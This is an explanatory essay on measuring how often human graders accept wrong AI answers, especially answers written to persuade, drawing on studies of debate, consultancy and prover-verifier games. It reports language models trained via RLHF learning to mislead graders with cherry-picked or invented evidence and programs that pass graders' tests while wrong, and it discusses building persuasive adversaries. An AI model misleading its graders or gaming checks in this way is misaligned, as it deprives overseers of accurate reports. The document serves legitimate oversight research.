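# How accurately people grade AI answers when the wrong ones are written to persuade

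## What it means for a human grader to be accurate

When no program can check an AI system's answer, a person, here called the grader, has to decide whether it is correct. Researchers combine these verdicts into benchmark scores, and AI developers use them in training to reward a model for answers that graders accept. Both the scores and the training are only as reliable as the grader. A grader who catches most ordinary mistakes may still accept a wrong answer written to look right, so a grader's accuracy depends partly on where the wrong answers come from.

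In *First Proof Second Batch* (June 2026), Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues gave four AI systems ten unpublished research problems in mathematics and recruited thirty experts to grade the thirty-nine solutions. One problem asked whether a certain equation for heat flow under random noise has at most one statistical steady state. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro returned a purportedly complete and unconditional proof that it does. It correctly proved the easy part, that a steady state exists. For the hard part, it cited a published result that a certain property holds almost everywhere, but used it as though the property held everywhere, which concealed the main difficulty. All three experts who read the proof rejected it, though Abouzaid and colleagues remark that the error "would be subtle for a non-expert to isolate".

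A non-expert grader with the same task must accept or reject the answer. The text is fluent and much of it is right, but one word in its use of a theorem is wrong.

### Hit rate and false acceptance rate

The ground truth is the correct verdict on an answer, which the experimenters know and the grader does not. That verdict depends on whether graders are marking conclusions or proofs. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro gave a flawed proof of a true statement (another system in the same test did prove it), so graders should accept the submission if they are marking conclusions and reject it if they are marking proofs. First Proof marked proofs, but it had no answer key for the AI proofs apart from its experts' own verdicts, so we can't tell from its results how often those experts were wrong. Measuring graders' accuracy requires questions on which a slower or more expensive method has already established the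 correct verdict.

If we know which answers are correct, we can describe a grader's accuracy with two numbers. The hit rate, h, is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts. The false acceptance rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. An accurate grader has a high h and a low f. Many papers call h "recall" and f the "false positive rate".

People often report neither, and give the share of all verdicts that were right. Suppose three invented graders each read 100 correct and 100 wrong answers:

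| Grader | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right verdicts out of 200 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90 | 40 | 150 | 75% |
| Middling | 75 | 25 | 150 | 75% |
| Strict | 60 | 10 | 150 | 75% |

All three graders have the same value in the last column, but the lenient one accepts four times as many wrong answers as the strict one.

Overall accuracy is an average of h and 1 − f, and the weights come from the base rate p, the share of correct answers in the pile:

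overall accuracy = p × h + (1 − p) × (1 − f)

In the table p is one half. Real piles are seldom so balanced. In the third round of the same mathematics benchmark, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil, a program that makes repeated calls to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 9 of 10 problems right. GPT-6 Astra on its own got 7, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 got none. Imagine a grader who accepts every answer without reading it. Supposing ten answers from each system, this grader is 90% accurate on ProofCouncil, 70% accurate on GPT-6 Astra and 0% accurate on the Kimi system, with h and f both at 100% throughout. (The round's scoring encouraged systems to leave a problem blank rather than answer it wrongly, so the real piles may have been smaller.)

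When 90% of the answers are right, a grader who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%. Both graders in the table who read the answers do worse. The lenient grader scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6, which is 87%, and the strict grader scores 63%. As models improve and p approaches 1, overall accuracy approaches the hit rate, and f has almost no effect on it. We therefore learn very little about how well graders catch a strong model's mistakes from their high overall accuracy.

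*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. This is easy to confuse with the false acceptance rate f, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted. Unlike f, false trust depends on how many of the graded answers are correct. The lenient grader in the table accepts 130 answers, 40 of them wrong, so false trust is 31%. For the same grader, it would fall to about 5% if 90% of the answers were correct and rise to 80% if only 10% were. The AI in that study was right half the time, so the study's false-trust figures apply to that mix of right and wrong answers.

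### Ordinary mistakes and deliberate ones

The rate f is not a fixed trait of a grader either, because some wrong answers are easier to catch than others. In the typical condition, the wrong answers are mistakes that a model makes while trying to be right. The heat-flow proof is an example, because the prompt asked for a complete and rigorous proof and nobody wanted to fool the experts. In the adversarial condition, a person or a model (the adversary) writes wrong answers on purpose and argues for them so that the grader will accept them.

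The adversarial gap is the false acceptance rate in the adversarial condition minus the rate in the typical one. If graders accept 25% of ordinary mistakes and 45% of those written to persuade, the gap is 20 percentage points. A small gap doesn't prove that someone grades well, since a grader who accepts everything or rejects everything has a gap of zero. Interpreting the gap therefore requires h and both values of f.

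### Why a capable model's errors are not a random sample

Even when nobody is attacking the graders, the typical accuracy figure is often not enough. It would be enough if the mistakes that reach a grader were a fixed or random sample of the mistakes a model can make, but often they have already been selected for human approval.

The filter can raise f even when graders are equally accurate. Suppose that of 100 wrong answers, 50 contain an obvious error that a grader accepts 10% of the time and 50 contain a subtle error that a grader accepts 60% of the time. The first grader accepts 5 of the obvious ones and 30 of the subtle ones, so f is 35%. If only those 35 go to a second grader with the same acceptance rates, that grader accepts about 18 or 19 of them, and f rises to 53%. The filter has removed 65 wrong answers, but the 35% measured beforehand understates how often graders accept the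 ones that remain.

People can also accept wrong answers when they choose which ones to publish, even though they have good reason to be careful. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), about the first round of the First Proof benchmark in February 2026, says that for some problems, which it does not name, the company presented the best of a few attempts, "selected by human judgment". It also says that the company first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Scientific American wrote that the vast bulk of submissions to that round appeared to be "very convincing nonsense", and that experts were soon questioning several that had at first looked credible.

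The same thing happened later in the year with more polished work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven mathematics preprints released by OpenAI. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which the company's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect human verdicts on a model's outputs, build an automatic reward that imitates those verdicts, and adjust the model many thousands of times to earn more of it. The reward drops for errors that people notice but not for errors they miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects graders. They trained small language models to answer questions about a long passage and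 to write programs, then asked people to grade outputs from before and after the training. Graders had three minutes to check an answer against the passage and ten minutes to check a program.

After training, human approval rose by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points on the reading questions, depending on the reward, and by 14.3 points on the programs, while correctness hardly changed. The false acceptance rate on the reading questions rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward that imitated human verdicts on that kind of question, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general-purpose reward. On the programs it rose by 18.3 points. Wen and colleagues computed these rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong cannot explain the rise.

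The programming task shows most plainly how wrong answers get past graders. In a pilot study, graders checked each program with about 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset, as a stand-in for human approval. After training, the model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed all the graders' tests. It also made fewer of the common errors people look for, and its code was harder to read. On the reading questions, the trained model's arguments contained cherry-picked or invented evidence.

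Nobody had asked the models to deceive, so these errors count as typical under the definition above, but a moderately skilled adversary might have written the same ones. Wen and colleagues attribute the effect to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism exists, but the models had only about 7 billion parameters, which was small even for 2024, so it is poor evidence of how large the effect is in a current model.

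Style can have a similar effect even when the errors stay the same. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that a text's assertiveness skews how many factual errors annotators perceive in it. They also offer preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's outputs disproportionately more assertive.

### Where the idea of a worst-case test came from

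Complexity theorists studied how to check the claims of untrusted experts long before people began grading AI answers. In an interactive proof, a trustworthy verifier with little computing power exchanges messages with a prover that has unlimited computing power but may be untrustworthy. The prover tries to convince the verifier that the answer to a yes-or-no question is "yes". Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, state two requirements for such a system. It is complete if, whenever the true answer is "yes", some prover can always convince the verifier of it. It is sound if, whenever the true answer is "no", no prover can trick the verifier into saying "yes".

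One example shows both requirements. A verifier must decide whether an image contains a blue plus sign, and a prover may send it a pair of coordinates. If there is a plus, the prover sends its location, and the verifier looks there and accepts. If there is none, a dishonest prover can do no better than send the location of the patch that looks most like a plus, and the verifier looks there and rejects. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover because it can check the claim by looking at one spot.

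Perfect completeness requires a grader to accept every correct answer that is well presented (h = 100%), and perfect soundness requires them to reject every wrong answer, no matter who wrote it (f = 0). Soundness is therefore a worst-case requirement, so testing a grader on ordinary mistakes, however many, can't show that they meet it.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested human graders in what they present as a worst-case variant of RLHF. In their consultancy protocol, an expert who has read a story argues for one of two answers to a question about it, with no second expert to argue back. A grader who cannot read the story decides whether to believe the expert. As in RLHF, a person who knows less has to judge a single expert who may be unreliable. But while a model might become dishonest during training, the experiment randomly assigns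 experts the wrong answer half the time. Graders were right 74% of the time overall, compared with 50% for someone who believes every expert. Michael and colleagues point out that a model in ordinary use may be right much more often than half the time.

In the same year, AI safety researchers proposed a more general version, in which developers test a whole oversight procedure by checking whether it approves answers already known by other means to be bad.

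Neither people nor neural networks can meet the two requirements in full. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) therefore relaxed them in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, where they trained models to write solutions that are easier to check. They asked for high recall on a helpful prover's solutions and a low false positive rate on adversarial solutions produced with a limited amount of optimisation. For human graders, these rates correspond to h and the adversarial f. They also restricted the adversary to the same family of models as the helpful prover, because they cared about whether one can trust a system of a given size, design and training.

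Soundness is a claim about all adversaries, but an experiment can only try a few. Sampling error aside, a measured false acceptance rate of 45% shows that the worst-case rate is at least 45%. A measured rate of 5% may mean that the graders are good or that the adversary was weak. Kirchner and colleagues accept this limit for their own verifiers, and note that a test comes closer to measuring soundness as its set of attacks becomes more comprehensive.

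## Setting up the test: conditions, questions, graders and adversary

To measure the adversarial gap, an experimenter collects ordinary wrong answers and deliberately wrong ones, mixes both with correct answers, and asks people to grade the unlabeled answers. Most of the work is making sure the two kinds of wrong answer differ only in how they were produced.

### Conditions

An experiment like this can make three comparisons, and only one of them measures the gap. (A protocol here means the whole grading procedure: what graders see, how long they have, what help they get and how the experimenter combines their verdicts.)

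| What varies | What stays the same | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong answers | Writer and protocol | Whether graders can tell right from wrong at all (h against f) |
| Ordinary or deliberately wrong answers | Questions, graders and protocol | The adversarial gap |
| One protocol or another | Questions and adversary | Which protocol protects graders better |

Michael and colleagues compared consultancy with debate, in which two experts argue for opposing answers to the same grader. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison with language models as the experts. In both experiments, an expert argued deliberately for every wrong answer. The results show how often people believe a dishonest expert and whether a second expert helps, but neither experiment had a typical condition,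 so the adversarial gap cannot be calculated from the published figures.

Ordinary mistakes and adversarial answers should come from the same questions. The model tends to make mistakes on hard questions, whereas an adversary can write a wrong answer to any question. Suppose graders accept 30% of ordinary mistakes on hard questions, 50% of adversarial answers to hard questions, and 20% of adversarial answers to easy ones. The gap on hard questions is 20 points. If half of the adversarial answers are to easy questions, graders accept 35% of them overall, and the gap appears to be 5 points.

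The experimenter also has to decide whether the adversary must defend the same wrong answer that the model reached by accident or can choose its own. Requiring the same answer isolates the effect of the argument. Letting the adversary choose is more realistic, because part of the skill is picking a defensible wrong answer.

The person or model that writes the wrong answers should also argue for the correct ones, within the same length limits. If only the wrong answers are polished, graders can learn to distrust polish, and f falls even though nobody has become better at finding errors. Small cues can still reveal which answers are wrong. Michael and colleagues noticed that debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write, so the grader saw neither speech until both were finished. A quick check is to ask someone to sort right answers from wrong using only length, layout and response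 time. If they beat chance, those cues are giving away information about which answers are correct.

Some graders should see the question and the answer with no explanation. When Khan and colleagues showed people only a question and two possible answers, they picked the right one 60% of the time. Measuring the effect of the experts' arguments from a baseline of 50% would therefore overstate how much they helped. Khan and colleagues used a separate batch of 24 questions for this test, because graders who have already seen a question can't judge it as if it were new. A cleaner design would use every question in every condition and give each version to different graders.

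The right baseline can also lie below 50%. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants discussed questions with an AI assistant, which in the last conversation always argued against the participant's initial answer. The researchers used the question each participant was least confident about, and the chance baseline for agreeing with the assistant averaged 40%. A persuasion rate of 45% would therefore be a modest success, though it would look like a failure against a 50% baseline.

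The baseline for the adversarial condition is the share of wrong answers that graders accept without an explanation. If graders accept a smaller share when the adversary argues that the wrong answers are correct, its arguments are helping the graders.

### Questions

The experimenter must know the correct verdict, and the grader must be unable to look it up. Several setups make this possible, and they test different weaknesses.

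One way to weaken the grader is to withhold a source text. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues both used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, and kept only the questions about old science-fiction stories. General knowledge is of little use because the stories are invented. In 91% of the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, graders initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Withholding the text gives the experimenter firm control over the grader's weakness, but that weakness is a lack of information. This differs from the problem of a grader who has a whole proof and can't follow it, and Michael and colleagues caution that their result may not carry over to gaps in reasoning skill.

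Limiting the grader's time makes the test more like paid grading work, where people have minutes per answer. But graders may use that time to skim the source and ignore the argument. Michael and colleagues suspect that this happened in earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, who gave graders 90 seconds with the passage and found that debate didn't help. If graders do as well in the baseline, without the explanation, as they do with it, they probably aren't using it. A value of f measured under a time limit applies only to that limit, so the two should be reported together.

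A third option is to recruit graders from another specialty, such as chemists to grade physics. They can read the answers but lack the knowledge to check them, so this option most closely matches a person grading a model that knows more than they do. It is harder to control, because some chemists know a lot of physics and all of them can search the web unless someone stops them. The adversary also has to know the subject. When Khan and colleagues tried GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, with AI graders, they found that their debaters knew too little to argue persuasively. Models have improved so much since then that this is unlikely to be a problem.

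The answer key will contain some errors whichever method the experimenter uses. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every annotator with unlimited time had answered correctly and called unambiguous. Michael and colleagues filtered in a similar way, but their debaters, who had read the stories, rated 10% of the answers in the key as totally ambiguous and another 3% as wrong or probably wrong. The researchers estimated from those ratings that a grader could reach at most about 92.5% accuracy.

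Suppose 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually right, and graders accept right answers 85% of the time. A true f of 20% then shows up as 23%, and a true f of 40% as 42%, so the gap shrinks only from 20 points to 19. The gap changes much more if the adversary can pick its questions, because a "wrong" answer is easiest to defend on disputed questions. A second expert should therefore review the adversarial answers that graders accepted most often.

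### Graders

Graders judge the same evidence differently depending on how many wrong answers they expect. Suppose a grader notices an oddity in an answer, of a kind three times as common in wrong answers as in correct ones. If the grader believes that half the answers are wrong, this one now has a 25% chance of being correct, and they should reject it. If they believe that only 10% are wrong, the chance is 75%, and they should accept it.

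Michael and colleagues gave the consultant the wrong side half the time and explained the set-up to their graders. This design reduces the grading needed, since 80 wrong answers require a set of 160, compared with 800 if only 10% are wrong. But it also makes graders more suspicious, so f measured this way probably understates how often the same people accept wrong answers from a model that is usually right. A smaller run with a realistic share of wrong answers would measure the difference. Not telling graders the share doesn't avoid the problem, because they will form their own estimate as they go, and f will drift during the session.

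Graders also need a reason to read carefully. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* describes a bonus of $0.25 for each right verdict, on the grounds that people with nothing at stake may accept or reject by default. The bonus works when half the answers are wrong, but when most are correct, graders can earn most of it by accepting everything.

A better method is to ask graders for a probability and pay them by a proper scoring rule. A scoring rule assigns a score based on the stated probability and the correct answer. It is proper if graders get the highest expected score they can by stating what they believe, and strictly proper if every other statement gives a lower one. Michael and colleagues used the logarithmic rule, in which the score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the grader gave to the correct answer. They subtracted 0.05 for each extra round of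 argument the grader requested.

Under the logarithmic rule, a grader who is 70% sure has an expected score of −0.88 if they state 70%, −1.10 if they state 90% and −1.00 if they state 50%, so they score best by stating their true confidence. A rule that paid £1 times the probability placed on the truth would reward overconfidence, because the same grader would earn 58p on average by stating 70% and 70p by stating 100%.

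The logarithmic rule is awkward for paying people because it has no lower limit, so a grader who puts 0% on the truth loses an infinite amount. Michael and colleagues used it for a leaderboard and paid by the hour. An experimenter who wants to pay by score can use a quadratic rule, such as £1 × (1 − (1 − q)²), where q is the probability given to the truth. This rule is also strictly proper, and it never pays less than zero. Under either rule, the experimenter should decide in advance what stated probability counts as acceptance.

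Studies differ on whether to give graders feedback. Michael and colleagues showed graders the correct answer after every session and held regular meetings about mistakes, because they wanted to know how well people do once both sides have adapted. Their graders also took turns as the experts, so they had practised defending wrong answers. Khan and colleagues gave no feedback after the training phase, to limit learning. If the graders behind a benchmark never find out which of their verdicts were wrong, a test with feedback will overstate their accuracy. Comparing f in the first and second halves of the test shows how much the test's graders learned.

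It also helps to ask graders afterwards what they thought was going on. *Do People Trust AI Assistants* includes a question on whether any incorrect statements were accidental or the result of an instruction to mislead. If graders can tell which answers were adversarial, the experiment has measured how they grade answers they know are meant to mislead them.

Finally, the result depends on who did the grading. Khan and colleagues started with 30 graders and kept 21, chosen for how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. Vetted graders like these may do better than the ones a company hires in bulk.

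### How many wrong answers to collect

Only wrong answers carry information about f, so the number of wrong answers decides whether a test can detect a gap. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists), the number needed in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [f₁(1 − f₁) + f₂(1 − f₂)] / (f₂ − f₁)²

where f₁ is the typical rate and f₂ the adversarial one. For 20% against 40%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 and the denominator is 0.04, so n is about 80.

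The formula is for independent verdicts, but a grader who accepts one wrong answer is likely to accept the next. If each grader judges m wrong answers and their verdicts correlate at ρ, the required number of verdicts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten wrong answers per grader and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each condition needs about 150 verdicts instead of 80, or 15 graders.

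| Typical f against adversarial f | Independent verdicts | Ten per grader, correlation 0.1 | Ten per grader, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% against 30% | 290 | 550 | 1,070 |
| 20% against 40% | 80 | 150 | 290 |
| 20% against 50% | 36 | 68 | 130 |

The last column is plausible. Khan and colleagues found that graders' accuracy varied far more when a consultant argued for the wrong answer than for the right one, and variation between graders raises the correlation. The table assumes that different people grade each condition. If every grader sees both kinds of wrong answer, differences in general gullibility partly cancel, and the test needs fewer answers.

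Verdicts on the same answer are also correlated. Three hundred verdicts on twenty wrong answers show how well people grade those twenty, but are a much weaker guide to how well they would grade the adversary's next answers, so it is better to collect many wrong answers with a few verdicts each.

Published tests are often small by this standard. Michael and colleagues collected 96 consultancies with human experts. If half defended a wrong answer, a false acceptance rate near 40% would have a margin of error of about 14 points, even before correcting for correlated verdicts. A test with 50 wrong answers can therefore find no significant gap even when one exists.

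### Adversary

The options below are ordered from weakest to strongest by how much effort goes into finding something a grader will accept. The order is approximate, because a strong model given a simple instruction can beat a weak model using an elaborate method.

The simplest way to produce wrong answers is to plant errors. Someone changes a step in a correct answer, so the experimenter knows exactly what is wrong and where. But nobody reworks the rest of the answer to hide the change, so the test measures how carefully graders check more than how well they resist persuasion.

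The next option is a model instructed to argue for a wrong answer. This is easy to set up, but models trained to be honest can be unconvincing when they argue for something false. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when defending the wrong side, which inflates graders' accuracy, and that rewording a small part of the consultant's instructions caused concessions on an extra 3% of questions. Michael and colleagues found that graders were more accurate when GPT-4 defended a wrong answer than when it defended a right one. The clearest sign of this problem is a negative adversarial gap, which means that the adversary is less convincing than the model's honest mistakes. An experimenter who finds one should look for a better adversary before drawing conclusions about the graders.

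Skilled human debaters don't concede by accident, and Michael and colleagues recruited mainly from a university debate team. But people are slow and expensive, and they can't write a wrong proof in a field they don't know.

A stronger method is to produce several drafts and keep the one that a stand-in grader rates most convincing. Khan and colleagues used another model as the stand-in. As they chose from more drafts, consultants' persuasiveness increased more when they defended wrong answers than when they defended right ones, and the AI graders became less accurate. With GPT-4-Turbo, the benefit of extra drafts levelled off at about sixteen.

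Using a model to select persuasive arguments works only as well as the model stands in for human graders. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters' persuasiveness much as chess players are rated, using contests that models judged. GPT-4-Turbo with sixteen drafts scored 141, Claude 2.1 with four drafts scored 79, and GPT-3.5 with sixteen scored −60. Human graders found the other two models less persuasive than GPT-4-Turbo but hardly distinguished between them, despite the 139-point gap. Different things evidently persuade humans and models, so an experimenter should try candidate adversaries on a few people before choosing one.

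Training a model to persuade should give the strongest adversary, since training for human approval alone raised f sharply in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It is also the most expensive option, again depends on a stand-in grader, and produces a model that is good at deceiving people. The test records also need careful handling, because someone could use transcripts labeled by whether they persuaded a person to train another persuasive model.

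*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that bear on whether a model or a skilled human makes the better adversary. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without knowing which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

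AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary members of the public did, 5.6 points further than the top performers from a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. They also beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect above the AI average. In the fourth experiment, the AI raised more than three times as much for a charity as canvassers did, again relative to a control group.

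Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk to the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. Their persuasiveness improved only slightly, by an amount too small to distinguish from chance, and the AI was still more persuasive. Its replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When the researchers held it to roughly the length and speed of a human debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

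The experiment measured opinions and small donations, so it gives no false acceptance rate. A grader can sometimes check a step in a proof, but nobody can check in the same way whether a policy is a good idea. In a finding closer to grading, Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' factual claims and found that the share that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The effects faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but a grader gives a verdict immediately, so the first figure is the relevant one.

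On this evidence, an experimenter in late 2026 should start with a strong current model as the adversary and use skilled humans as a check. A test that caps every answer at a few dozen words may remove most of the model's advantage, and the f it measures won't apply to graders who read several pages at a time.

### Why measured accuracy is only an upper bound

A test can try only a few adversaries, so the share of wrong answers that graders catch in it, 1 − f, is an upper bound on the share they would catch in the worst case. Michael and colleagues admit that their graders may have done well partly because the dishonest debaters missed stronger strategies. They point out that reading the transcripts can't settle this, because the reader would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the grader would have believed it.

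The worst case can also cover the choice of question and grader. Suppose f is 20% on average, but 5% on half the questions and 35% on the other half. An adversary that can steer towards the second half can raise f to 35% without improving its arguments. It could also raise f by choosing graders who are easier to persuade. In a benchmark with fixed questions and randomly assigned graders, however, the average over both is the right figure, and only the adversary's skill is uncertain.

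The worst grader's score in the data is an unreliable estimate of the worst case. If fifteen graders each have a true f of 20% and judge ten wrong answers, there is an 86% chance that at least one of them accepts four or more, and so appears to have an f of 40% or higher through bad luck alone. To find out whether a grader is really worse than the rest, the experimenter has to test that grader again on new answers.

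Repeated attempts make a moderate f much more serious. If graders accept 20% of wrong answers and an adversary makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With an f of 5% it is still 23%. Attempts are seldom fully independent, since some questions are easy to check however often the adversary tries. With the split above, where f is 5% on half the questions and 35% on the rest, the chance that at least one of five attempts at the same question succeeds is 56% on average. The single-attempt rate suits a benchmark that accepts one answer per question. If a model can revise and resubmit after each rejection, or someone generates many answers and forwards only those a grader liked, the experimenter should allow the adversary as many attempts as the real procedure does.

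### Repeating the test

A measured f applies only to the protocol used to measure it. If the organisers give graders more time, add a checklist or require two people to agree, they have to run the test again with new adversarial answers. The old answers were written to get past the old rules, so they will probably make any change look like an improvement. The adversary should know all the new rules and have time to try out answers against them, as a model trained under those rules would.

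There is some evidence that protocols differ in how well they withstand an adversary trained against them. In *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking*, researchers trained a language model to play a word game and used short programs with built-in flaws in place of human graders. Under a basic protocol, rewarding the model for fooling a program that skipped some of its checks cut the program's accuracy from 43% to 25%. When a second model supplied criticisms for the program to judge, the same reward left accuracy at 91%. Programs judging a word game are very different from people reading proofs, but the researchers could detect the difference between protocols only because they trained a new adversary against each one.

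## Results when the grader cannot see the source material

Most of the evidence on how people grade deliberately wrong answers comes from the short-story experiments, where the expert has read the story and the grader hasn't. These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are weak evidence of how persuasive current models are. They are more useful for learning how graders cope with an expert who can hide the evidence.

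### One expert arguing alone

Michael and colleagues ran 413 sessions with 19 participants between February and August 2023. The experts, who were people in some sessions and GPT-4 in others, argued in writing and could quote short passages, which the software highlighted so that the grader knew they were genuine. The grader could ask questions and chose when to stop.

| Experts | Sessions | Right verdicts | Correct answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
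|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | about 88% | 40% |
| GPT-4 alone (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 74% | 13% |
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 84% | 16% |
| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 78% | 22% |

The 88% follows from the other figures in its row if half of the consultants were dishonest, as the design intended. In a debate, the grader picks one of two answers, so accepting the wrong one means rejecting the right one, and h and f add up to 100%.

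On the same assumption, about 19 of 48 dishonest human consultants succeeded, so the 95% interval around the 40% runs from 27% to 54%.

Graders began these sessions with almost no idea which answer was right, so random guessing would have led them to accept half of the wrong answers. A dishonest consultant can't get that 50% acceptance rate by staying silent, because the grader can see which answer the consultant is defending and would take silence as an admission that it was wrong. On average, graders who talked to a dishonest consultant did slightly better than chance, but the interval is wide enough to include no benefit.

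### How a weak liar makes grading look safe

GPT-4 was bad at arguing for wrong answers. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as human consultants did, and about a quarter of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Graders rejected 87% of its wrong answers but accepted only 74% of its correct ones. Michael and colleagues suggest that a grader who catches a clumsy lie knows which answer is right. An honest consultant gives the grader no such proof, so the grader stays somewhat unsure.

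Graders were wrong less often when GPT-4 lied than when it argued honestly, but that difference could easily be chance. If half of the 76 sessions were dishonest, graders made five mistakes in those sessions and ten in the honest ones. It is much harder to explain by chance why graders were wrong 13% of the time when GPT-4 lied and 40% of the time when humans lied.

Consultancy let through three times as many wrong answers when a skilled person did the lying as when GPT-4 did. A developer who tested it with GPT-4 alone in 2023 would have measured an f of 13% and an overall accuracy of 80%, slightly better than debate with the same model, and might have concluded that a second expert wasn't worth paying for. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, about experiments in which people who couldn't program judged answers to coding questions, makes the related point that a valid test needs a consultant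 who can fool the grader. If the consultant can't, adding a second expert can't reduce how often the grader is fooled.

General distrust also accounts for some of the 13%. Graders accepted about 64% of all the answers that human consultants defended, right or wrong, but only about 43% of those that GPT-4 defended. A grader who becomes warier of everything will catch more lies but also reject more correct answers. So if a model is obviously unreliable when it lies, a low f can come partly from wariness that graders would drop with a more convincing model.

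Later models are more convincing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, was better at steering online quiz takers towards wrong answers than humans who had an incentive to do so. No one seems to have published a repeat of the short-story experiments with human graders and a model from 2025 or 2026.

### How the liars succeeded

Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of the wrong verdicts in the human sessions, sometimes giving several for one session. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the grader failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 24%, the consultant appealed to a mistaken hunch the grader held, and in 20% the grader overlooked a clear argument for the right answer. Rhetoric and style swayed the grader in only 8%.

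Dishonest consultants won mostly by leaving things out. If a grader asks for evidence supporting the other answer, a dishonest consultant can claim that the story contains none, which an honest consultant may truthfully say too. In feedback sessions, participants advised dishonest consultants to deny that such evidence existed, or to act cooperative if the grader became suspicious. Graders learned to ask for particular lines of the story, sometimes chosen at random, and to present their own version of events to the consultant, who then had to look for quotations that disproved it.

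These are good habits for questioning an expert, but they work because a short story is small enough to search by sampling. Michael and colleagues expect the problem to get worse with larger bodies of evidence or more powerful experts.

Graders were also too confident. Graders in human consultancies averaged −1.24 under the logarithmic scoring rule, although they were right 74% of the time. Someone who reported 50% confidence at the start and stopped would have scored −1. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the loss. A grader who was right 74% of the time and always reported 74% confidence would have averaged −0.83 before that penalty, so much of the remaining loss came from people who were sure of a wrong answer.

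### Adding a second expert

With two human experts arguing against each other, graders were right 84% of the time, and the transcripts were about two-thirds as long. Almost all of the improvement was in f, which fell from 40% to 16%, while h fell from about 88% to 84%. A second expert who has read the story can quote passages that the first one left out.

The evidence for this improvement is weak. The difference of 10 percentage points has a p-value of 0.04, and its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 21 points. Michael and colleagues began the consultancies partway through the project, with a somewhat different mix of participants, so the comparison isn't cleanly randomised. The difference was still barely significant after they adjusted for who was grading.

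In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had missed useful evidence, and in 33% the grader had stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, before anyone could reply. Michael and colleagues argue that such mistakes should become rarer with practice, whereas hidden evidence should become more common as liars improve. That is plausible, but better debaters would also be better at defending wrong answers, and the researchers acknowledge that only further experiments can show which effect is larger.

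Khan and colleagues provide stronger evidence that debate helps, with 953 verdicts on 47 questions. GPT-4-Turbo played the experts, using the best of sixteen drafts for each argument. Both protocols lasted three rounds and had the same 900-word limit. Graders were right 78% of the time in consultancy and 88% in debate. Their accuracy was higher in debate both when they could question the experts (p = 0.048) and when they only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001).

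Khan and colleagues plot accuracy separately for consultants defending the right answer and those defending the wrong one, and we can also estimate the two figures from their error analysis. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the grader couldn't extract key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. In another 13%, a consultant defending the right answer had chosen poor quotations. Between 74% and 87% of the mistakes therefore involved a consultant defending the wrong answer. Since graders made mistakes in 22% of consultancies, and half of the consultants were defending the wrong answer, graders accepted between about 33% and 38% of wrong answers (f) and around 90% of right ones (h).

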